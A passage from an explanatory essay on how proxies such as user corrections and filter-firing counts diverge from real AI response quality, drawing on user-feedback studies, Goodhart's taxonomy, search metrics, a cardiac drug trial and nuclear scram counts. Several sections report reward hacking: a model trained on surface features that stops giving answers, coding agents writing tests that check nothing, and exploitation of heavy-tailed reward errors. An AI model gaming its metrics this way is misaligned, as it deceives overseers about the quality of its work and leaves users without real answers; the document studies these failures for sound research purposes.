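The chance of a correction also varies between users. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof sampled 1,000 conversations a month over 27 months from a larger version of WildChat. They excluded two unusual groups, one of them apparently generated by somebody running a chatbot in an online game, which left 20,969 conversations. A language model rated how fluently each user worked with the AI, and the researchers tagged failures as before. The figures below are per 100 conversations:

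| | Highest fluency | Lowest fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64 | 24 |
| Conversations with only visible failures | 38 | 3 |
| Conversations with only invisible failures | 14 | 21 |
| Average task complexity (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Fluent users' conversations contained failures 2.7 times as often as those of the least fluent users, but visible failures about 13 times as often. A company that relied on complaints would greatly overstate how much worse the AI served its fluent users. Fluent users set much harder tasks, yet they had fewer wholly invisible failures and succeeded more often on complex tasks. When Potts and Sudhof controlled for complexity and conversation length, higher fluency predicted both more success and more visible failures.

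This result is partly circular. The model that rated fluency used behaviour such as refining a request over several messages and questioning the AI's output, and passive acceptance was the strongest single sign of low fluency. The tagging model used much the same behaviour to classify failures as visible or not. Failures may also make users appear more fluent, because a user who gets the right answer first time has nothing to push back on and so shows less evidence of skill. This could inflate both the gap between 64 and 24 per cent and the gap in visibility.

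Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures users' experience with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by the number of sessions they have had. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also supervised fewer actions in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 per cent.

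Anthropic says experienced users interrupt more because they supervise differently. New users approve each action before it happens, so they can object by refusing permission, while users who have turned on automatic approval have to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise with experience even if users objected to the same number of actions. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may be better at recognising trouble. Comparing users by experience can't separate these explanations, and people who reach 750 sessions probably differed from the start from those who gave up after 10.

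Users may interrupt or correct an agent that has done nothing wrong. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. But in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone, in 7 per cent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 per cent they had changed the requirements. So at least 19 per cent of interruptions give no clear sign that the agent did anything wrong. Some of the 32 per cent may not either, since the user could have forgotten to mention the missing context.

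An agent can also prevent corrections by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If an update made it ask more often, interruptions might fall, but users would be better off only if they needed the questions.

Fewer interventions sometimes accompany better work. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without that separate measure of success, we couldn't tell whether the drop was good news, because interventions could also have fallen if staff had stopped checking.

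Product changes make the numbers harder to compare over time. Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which a classifier decides on risky actions, the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A user who never changes the settings now receives fewer permission requests and so has fewer chances to refuse. Any change in interruption rates after the switch would partly reflect the new default.

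Inexperience can also change what silence means. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's knowledge of the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of those with novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. So a novice who goes quiet after an error is more likely than other users to have given up. The knowledge rating has the same weakness as the fluency scores, because it was based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

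In the same analysis, managers had slightly higher rates of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for. A company that counted positive signals, such as thanks, instead of complaints would still be measuring its users' habits along with its responses.

### Whether the content of corrections helps

A correction usually includes details about what was wrong with the answer. If a customer writes "the refund period is 30 days, not 14", the company can fix that answer, even if the number of such messages is a poor measure of quality. Researchers disagree about how much the content of corrections helps a language model.

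In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations from two datasets, WildChat and LMSYS, the second of which comes from a site where people compare models. They annotated 109 conversations by hand and found that negative feedback was common in later messages, while praise was rare. Some users praised the AI for complying with improper requests, or to encourage it to perform harmful tasks. A developer who trained a model on user approval would reward it for these responses too.

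Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite responses that had drawn negative feedback, once using the user's complaint and once starting again from the original request. A reward model, trained to score responses, compared the two versions. On the LMSYS conversations, the version that used the complaint won only 48 per cent of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19 per cent when it wasn't.

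Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained two small models on rewrites from each collection, comparing rewrites that used the complaint with rewrites that ignored it. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions written by people, using the complaint raised the score in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered the score in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

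Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback works and the automated judges fail to recognise it. To test this they needed responses with known errors, so they took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant four kinds of mistake. For example, it might shorten an instruction to delete inactive accounts so that the command deleted every account. A language model then tried to repair each answer, with or without simulated feedback that explained the problem. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints. These are the shares of problems that each model fixed, as another model judged them:

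| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues next asked a judge to choose between the two repaired versions in cases where feedback had led to a fix and the other attempt had failed. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as an error. On the planted errors, it preferred the fixed answer 54.6 per cent of the time for the larger model and 80.9 per cent for the smaller one. On the real complaints, the figures were 34 and 54 per cent. When two answers differed only in the planted mistake, the judge identified the right one at least 96.6 per cent of the time. It did much worse when the answers also differed in other ways, and the researchers found signs that it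 favoured stylistic changes over corrections of substance.

The planted errors are good evidence that a judge can overlook a repair. The evidence from real complaints is weaker, because a fix counted as successful if the new answer addressed the user's feedback. A revision written by someone who has seen the feedback has an obvious advantage on that test, even if the user was mistaken. When human annotators checked a sample, their agreement with the automated verdicts had a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. The judge may have been right in some of the cases where it appeared to choose wrongly.

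The simulated feedback was also unusually helpful because it included instructions for fixing the mistake. With feedback that indicated only that something was wrong, the larger model's success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points and the smaller one's by 10.3. A customer who writes "that's wrong" therefore provides some useful information, but much less than one who gives the right refund period.

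This reply explains Liu and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons fairly well, especially the 19 per cent result, because a reward model that is given only the original request has no information about what the user wanted changed. Whether it explains the drop on WildBench is less clear. An automated judge, GPT-4, marked that test too, so a bias towards style could have affected the scores. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise individual answers and did not train any, so they have not shown that training on the same feedback would help.

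Neither side shows that the number of corrections tracks quality, and one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggests that it would be a poor measure. Before testing the real complaints, they had a model pick out those with a usable lesson for everyone who might ask the same question, and only 47.9 per cent qualified. In one complaint that didn't qualify, a user had asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been good. The other 52.1 per cent can't all be counted as corrections of good responses, though, because a complaint too vague to act on could also fail this check.

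### Finding dissatisfaction in ordinary messages

Customers who reply in their own words don't label their corrections, so the company needs a rule or a model to find them, a step we have ignored so far. Whichever it uses will miss some corrections and flag some messages that aren't corrections. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback of any kind in conversations they had annotated. It found 35.9 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1 per cent of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. A newer or larger model might do better, but then the count of corrections could rise simply because the company had upgraded its detector.

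Users may also be dissatisfied without writing anything that looks like a complaint. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify responses that dissatisfied users from what the users wrote next. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked those responses. Of 824 messages, 17.8 per cent followed a marked response.

Saito and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as it loosens its threshold to catch more cases. Random guessing would score 17.8 per cent. The best detectors scored about 33 per cent, and GPT-5.1, which received instructions but no special training, reached at most 26.1 per cent. Reading the user's next message barely helped one small trained model, which scored 33.1 per cent with that message and 32.0 per cent with only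 the response before it.

These users knew they were dissatisfied, so the result is especially relevant to how likely users are to express dissatisfaction they have noticed. The detectors' low scores suggest that much of the dissatisfaction barely showed in the users' next messages. However, the dataset is small, and better detectors may find cues that these missed.

Some cues depended on how the user had written before. One user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop in an eight-word message, then responded to the draft with the single word "SHORTER". That message is easier to recognise as a complaint next to the longer one before it. Comparing a response with the next message could also cause detection errors. When a user received instructions for one part of a program and moved on to another part, the GPT models wrongly classified the change of subject as dissatisfaction. A company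 that counted every abrupt change of subject as a complaint would penalise the assistant for giving an answer good enough to let the user move on to the next task.

### What search engines learned from repeated and abandoned queries

Search engine developers had to interpret this kind of behaviour long before chatbot developers did. Rewording a query after seeing the results is close to correcting a response, and leaving without clicking anything is a silence much like that of a customer who never writes back.

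*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, very poor results. The bug occurred in an experiment that assigned users at random to different versions of the site, so its effects were easy to see. Users who got the poor results each made over 10 per cent more distinct queries, and revenue per user rose by over 30 per cent. They had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these were now more useful relative to the ordinary results.

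Two of Bing's main long-term goals were to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Judged by queries and revenue, the bug looked like a great success. Someone who treated the extra queries as corrections would have interpreted them properly, but that reading can fail as well. Kohavi and colleagues explain why by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

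A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. Then the results get worse, and the user needs 2.5 queries per session but has only 9 sessions a month. The total rises to 22.5 queries, even though the user has to work harder and uses the site less often.

Kohavi and colleagues wanted queries per session to fall, provided that people still completed their tasks. A fall could otherwise mean that people were giving up. They therefore preferred to judge experiments mainly by sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people return more often. An experiment couldn't measure the effect on users per month, because its design determined how many people saw each version. The researchers assumed that a better experience would eventually attract more users.

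Sessions per user would be a riskier proxy for the company with the refund assistant than for a search engine. People search the web for something new every day, but a customer who contacts the company three times in a week may be asking about the same unpaid refund. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks instead of sessions, but they had no good way to identify tasks. For the refund assistant, counting tasks would mean checking whether a returning customer had a new problem or the old one.

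Search companies initially treated an abandoned query, one that leads to no click, as a sign of dissatisfaction. That became harder to justify once search engines began to show answers on the results page, as Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*. Someone who wants to know tomorrow's weather can read the forecast there and leave.

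*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, a 2009 paper by Li, Huffman and Tokuda of Google, defined a good abandonment as one in which the results page met the user's need without a click or another query. The researchers examined abandoned queries on phones and computers in three locales. A significant portion of these queries might have been good abandonments, and the rate was significantly higher on phones than on computers in every locale. The same number of abandoned queries could therefore include more satisfied users on phones than on computers.

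These classifications depended on judging what the user had probably wanted. *Leaving So Soon?* gathered more direct evidence by asking people for their reason as they abandoned a search, and by surveying them afterwards. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with whether the person was satisfied, as can happen when the phone rings.

Most chatbot answers appear in full in the conversation, so a satisfied user often has no reason to click on anything or write again. An abrupt ending on its own is therefore weak evidence of the walkaways in Potts and Sudhof's data. The company could ask a random sample of customers, as they leave, whether they got what they needed. Customers who ignored the question might differ from those who answered, but the company would have some evidence about people who otherwise leave none.

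## Four ways optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

Suppose the managers now make the numbers of filter firings and user corrections into targets and ask the developers to reduce them. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that a proxy can diverge from its goal in at least four ways when people optimise for it. He and David Manheim developed these further and call them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. MIRI's *New paper* illustrates each with an example about height and basketball. The four often occur together, but some do more damage than others.

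### Regressional: high scores are partly luck

Anyone who selects for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player of six foot three. The simplest model is:

proxy = goal + noise

Suppose the company has the assistant write several drafts of each response, and an automatic check scores every draft. Each score is the sum of the draft's real quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a draft scores 4, its expected quality is 2, because quality and noise have the same distribution and are therefore expected to contribute equally to the score.

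If the variances differ, the best prediction of quality is still a straight line through the average. Its slope is the covariance of goal and proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. The noise is independent of the goal, so that covariance is just the variance of the goal, which gives:

expected goal = proxy × variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of noise)

With three times as much variance in the noise as in the goal, a draft that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 1. With equal variances, this is what happens on average when the company sends the highest-scoring draft:

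| Drafts to choose from | Score of the chosen draft | Quality of the chosen draft | Quality of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The same thing happens with the gate if the developers test 20 versions of the assistant for a week each and release the one with the fewest firings. That version is probably better than average, but its count was probably also low partly by chance. Its firings will tend to rise after release even if it hasn't changed.

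*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, objects that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law. It argues that people obviously can't select perfectly for something they measure imperfectly, and that this was true before anyone made the measure a target. Seven-foot basketball players are still better on average than those who are six foot three, so height is still a good measure. The reply suggests keeping the name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error. Manheim responded that the paper had already connected the regressional effect to the less obvious fact that, even when two variables are strongly correlated, the cases with the highest values of one often don't have the highest values of the other.

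The table mostly supports the objection. Quality rises with every increase in the number of drafts, and an extra point of score goes with half a point of quality at any score. Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition requires the statistical relationship to collapse, and it is hard to see what has collapsed here. The correlation between score and quality does weaken among high-scoring drafts. It is 0.71 across all drafts but about 0.27 among those that score above 4, because their scores are similar and they differ mainly in luck. This resembles Strathern's complaint that an examination mark nearly everyone gets is little help in choosing between candidates. But a company that suffers only from the regressional effect, though disappointed by the version it chose, will still have done better than by choosing at random.

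### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

Quality keeps rising in the table because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one draft in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. If the company accepts only drafts that score above 4, their average quality is about 1.5. If it raises the threshold to 8, almost no draft passes without the bug, and average quality falls to about 0.1, close to what it would be with no selection.

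A high enough threshold would exclude ordinary drafts that benefited from this bug, because the bug always adds the same amount. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, a still larger error is always possible. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out how the average quality of accepted responses changes as the threshold rises, assuming that the error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and very high quality is sufficiently rarer than very large errors, average quality eventually returns to the average of all responses. If large errors become rare faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted responses rises without limit.

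Heavy-tailed errors can also make a common training safeguard fail. Developers who train a language model to maximise a learned score usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model's behaviour. Suppose one response scores a million points too high. A model that gives this response once in 100,000 times raises its average score by 10, while almost all its other responses stay the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score this way with an arbitrarily small penalty and no gain in quality.

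They also examined two public reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed in most tests, though the results for one of them on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and a search for unusually high-scoring text covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

A proxy with light-tailed errors can still fail if the errors depend on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exactly right for any response more than one standard deviation from the average. The remaining, mediocre responses get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. To score 10 without an error, a response must be ten standard deviations better than average. A response at the top of the mediocre range needs an error of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations of the error, so almost every response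 that scores 10 is mediocre. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the responses that pass approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, rather than the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because better responses within that range need smaller errors to pass. With either limit, raising the threshold eventually stops improving average quality.

This dependence between error and quality is their preferred explanation for why quality has fallen when researchers optimised learned scores, even though the scores look light-tailed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related results as showing that optimisation remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail becomes relatively heavier. The objection to the regressional category is therefore strongest when the noise is independent and light-tailed, because otherwise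 the statistical relationship can collapse without anyone cheating.

### Extremal: an empty reply never triggers the gate

People learn how a proxy relates to its goal from ordinary cases, and that relationship may not hold when the proxy is extremely high or low. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A basketball scout who had learned from ordinary players that taller is better would have badly overestimated him.

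In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest version, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to a boundary, and the proxy plus a different constant beyond it. If the second constant is much lower, the goal falls when the proxy rises past the boundary. For a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, that limit is the boundary. The relationship can also be the same everywhere but too complicated to identify from a narrow range, as when a curve looks straight over a short stretch.

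Suppose the assistant's responses usually contain between 5 and 15 statements, and each statement has a 1 per cent chance of triggering the gate. Responses with 15 statements then trigger it 14 per cent of the time, and those with 5 trigger it 5 per cent of the time. Customers may also prefer the shorter responses, in which case a lower trigger rate goes with better responses. But a response with no statements never triggers the gate, so minimising the trigger rate would lead the assistant to send every customer an empty reply. A developer who had seen only responses of the usual length might expect them to keep improving as they got shorter.

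Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced something close to this by training a language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of its response, and ignored whether it gave an answer. These are the results on 320 test questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
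| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Sahoo and Shenk prove that a model gains nothing by committing to an answer when the score depends only on such surface features and these are equally easy to produce with or without an answer. Answering can even reduce the reward if it takes up space. The model was limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) per response and was instructed to put the answer last. By the end of training its responses filled the limit, so the answer was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how far the model had also learned to avoid answering, and the last row of the table rests on only about 35 answers. In either case, the score rose because there was no penalty for leaving out the answer. The gate has the same flaw, except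 that it favours short responses instead of long ones.

### Causal: removing the feedback button removes corrections

If a proxy is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it, changing the proxy may do nothing for the goal. MIRI's example is someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, treats all of Goodhart's law as this kind of mistake. In a simple test, a standard learning algorithm that could learn from actions other than its own made the mistake, while one that learned only from its own actions did not.

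Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where someone can intervene. The intervention can act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills. It can also act on an intermediate step between the goal and the proxy, or set the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the marks.

The feedback button is an intermediate step between a bad response and a correction. In Week 1 of the earlier example, customers noticed 588 failures and reported two in three of them. Together with 98 corrections that followed no failure, this gave the company a count of 490. If the company removes the button and customers then report only one in three, the count drops to 294 even if those 98 corrections stay the same, but there are still 980 failures. If the company removed every way to complain, the count would be zero however bad the responses were.

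The mechanisms can overlap. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes coding agents that write tests which run the code without checking its logic, and classifies this behaviour as extremal. Its example of the causal mechanism is an agent that writes passing tests without doing the development work that normally makes tests a sign of correct code. Both labels fit the first example, because those agents reach an extreme value of the proxy by intervening on it directly.

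### A medical trial in which the proxy improved and more patients died

In the 1980s, doctors had good evidence that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent premature beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one or the other. Nobody knew whether suppressing the beats would prevent deaths among heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms.

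The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial set out to answer this. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), participants had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first looked for a drug and dose that suppressed these beats in each of the 2,309 people recruited, using encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine. Heart recordings showed that they succeeded in 1,727 people, or 75 per cent. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The trial therefore tested the drugs in people whose premature beats, the proxy, were known to respond to them.

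After an average of 10 months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died about 2.5 times as often as those on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The organisers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

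The original correlation probably arose because a damaged heart produces extra beats and is also more likely to fail. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage, and must have done some harm themselves. The trial shows that suppressing the beats with these drugs was the wrong way to save these patients. It can't show that the beats are harmless, because the researchers did not establish how the drugs killed people, and a drug might reduce a real danger while creating a larger one. Maloney notes that another class of drugs, beta blockers, did improve survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

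Even careful observation of treated patients could have misled doctors. Patients whose beats were easy to suppress had fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, even after adjustment for other risk factors. A doctor comparing the groups might have concluded that suppression saved lives, when the first group was already at lower risk. The random comparison with a placebo revealed the harm by counting deaths. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether a change to its assistant helps would need to assign customers at random to the old and new versions and judge response quality separately from how often the filter fires.

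### Adversarial: the people being measured learn the rule

In the first three mechanisms, the company may misunderstand its own proxy. In the adversarial mechanism, someone else with a different aim learns how the company uses the proxy and acts on that knowledge. In MIRI's example, players who want to be picked lie about their height.

Suppose the company buys some of its responses from an outside supplier that wants to promote its own products. The gate is supposed to block promotions but is accidentally lenient towards bulleted lists. At first the leniency is just noise, because promotions are no more common in lists than elsewhere. Then the supplier discovers it and starts putting its promotions in lists. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this has two lines, in which X is the error in the company's proxy:

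company's proxy = company's goal + X

supplier's measure = supplier's goal × X

The supplier looks for responses that are high on both its own goal and X. When the company later selects responses with a high proxy value, it tends to select those with a high X, which now contain the promotions. The supplier therefore benefits from the same error that only disappointed the company in the regressional case.

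The supplier in this example needs no reward for passing the gate except the chance to advertise. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the name "cobra effect" for cases where the measurer creates the problem with an incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. If the company paid the supplier a bonus when the gate rarely fired, the supplier might move all difficult material into linked documents that the gate doesn't read. People with several tasks may also neglect whatever nobody measures, without deceiving anyone.

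The post that objected to the regressional category also calls the adversarial one too broad, and notes that it depends on who acts, while the others depend on statistics or causes. Manheim largely agreed, replying that every failure with several parties is fundamentally one of the single-party failures, caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. The supplier with the linked documents, for instance, is intervening directly on the proxy. The separate name is still useful because an opponent, unlike ordinary noise, adapts. If the company fixes the leniency towards lists, the supplier will look for another weakness.

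### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues look for a guarantee that improving a proxy can never make the goal worse. They compare policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. They call a proxy and a goal "hackable" if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal, and "unhackable" if no such pair of policies exists.

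Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot can raise its proxy score only by cleaning more of the counted rooms, which gains the owner at least 1 point, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1 point, so the owner never ends up worse off.

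That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time. The proxy gives them 0.6 and 0.5, but they are worth 0.6 and 1.5 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every way of acting at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, because small random variations are still possible.

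The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, where some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the policies' behaviour not vary along only a single line. A company choosing between five finished versions of its assistant has a finite list, while one that trains an assistant by many small adjustments is closer to the less favourable case. But the theorem doesn't imply that the firing rate is such a proxy, and checking this would require knowing the real quality of all five versions.

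Skalse and colleagues admit that their standard is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no realistic search would find them, and they write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser standard. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the goal under some existing policy, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the resulting policy does worse on the goal than the existing one. This is close to Neth's question of whether maximising a proxy makes things worse than they are today.

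Another approach is to accept an imperfect proxy and stop early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) simulated agents in small environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated goals and proxies. They increased the optimisation pressure step by step and looked for over-optimisation, in which performance on the goal rises and then falls. They found it in 19.3 per cent of their experiments and called it "common (albeit not universal)". The figure depends on how they generated the environments, so it is not an estimate of how often real targets fail.

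Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a team's responses start at zero for both safety and usefulness, and the two scores can add up to at most 10. The goal is safety plus twice the usefulness, while the proxy is twice the safety plus the usefulness. The quickest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of safety for each unit of usefulness, which also raises the goal. The team reaches the limit at a safety of 6.7 and a usefulness of 3.3, where the goal is 13.3. From there, it can raise the proxy only by trading usefulness for safety. If usefulness falls to zero, the proxy rises from 16.7 to 20 while the goal falls to 10.

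Reaching the limit doesn't always mean the goal will start to fall. If the goal had been twice the safety plus 1.5 times the usefulness, it would have kept rising all the way. A team that sees only the proxy can't tell whether the goal will fall or keep rising unless it knows roughly how much the proxy and the goal differ. Karwowski and colleagues measure this difference as the angle between the direction in which the proxy rises fastest and the direction in which the goal does. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees for the first goal and 10 for the second.

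Their rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour, as a fraction of its unobstructed rate, falls below the sine of the largest angle the team thinks possible. That threshold is 60 per cent for 37 degrees and about 18 per cent for 10 degrees. At the limit in the example, the rate drops to 32 per cent. Given their respective goals, a team that allowed for an angle of 37 degrees would be right to stop there, and a team confident that the angle was no more than about 10 degrees would be right to continue.

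The rule prevented over-optimisation in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any goal within the permitted angle might fall, which is often while the real goal is still rising. The rule also fails if the team underestimates the angle, and the result can then be as bad as with no rule.

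A commenter on the blog version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this assumes away the main problem, because maximising a proxy that is approximately right everywhere gives an approximately optimal result. The commenter's examples are of proxies that stop being even approximately right, as when Soviet factories were rewarded for the number of nails they produced and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The criticism is fair if the rule is applied to the company's gate, because the developers could estimate the angle from ordinary responses and get no warning about empty replies. It doesn't affect the proof, which requires a bound that holds for every possible policy.

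Limited optimisation can also be safe without a formula for when to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximises a proxy that contains too little information about the goal. It also proves that, however little information the designers can convey, there is some proxy that would let a sufficiently limited agent improve on the present situation. A similar target may therefore help when a few developers work towards it for a month but do harm when a training run searches millions of responses.

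These results support Goodhart's wording, that a regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure, over Hoskin's claim that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure. A company can reasonably expect some benefit from a target if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, responses stay within the range where someone has checked the proxy, the company's changes act on the causes of good responses, and nobody gains by misleading the company. The company cannot tell from the counts on its dashboard whether any of these conditions holds.

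## When managers and regulators set targets

Regulators also have to judge quality from counts, and one of them has used a count of gate firings for more than 25 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts how often each nuclear reactor has an unplanned scram, an emergency shutdown that stops the chain reaction within seconds. A protection system starts a scram automatically when, for example, the water level falls too low. An operator can also start one by hand. The NRC then calculates:

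score = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / critical hours in the last four quarters

A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction. According to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), 7,000 hours is about a year of operation for a reactor that is available 80 per cent of the time. Two scrams in 8,000 critical hours give a score of 1.75 per 7,000 hours. One scram in 2,000 hours would give 3.5, which is misleadingly high, so the NRC shows no score for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours. If a score crosses a threshold, the NRC monitors the plant more closely.

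Like any count of firings, the score could rise because of more disturbances or a more sensitive gate. Because a scram counts against the plant, an operator who is unsure whether to shut down might also wait to see if the plant recovers, which would improve the score but make the plant more dangerous. Safety drivers in self-driving cars may face similar pressure not to take the wheel.

### Did counting scrams make operators hesitate?

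The nuclear industry raised this worry long before the current indicator existed. In 1985 Zack Pate, president of the industry's standards body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), told the NRC that the industry could not risk having any operator "feel concern over initiating a scram". Pate wrote again in September 1989, comparing pressure to avoid scrams to pressure from an aviation regulator on pilots to take off. Taylor (1989) forwarded that letter to the NRC's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*.

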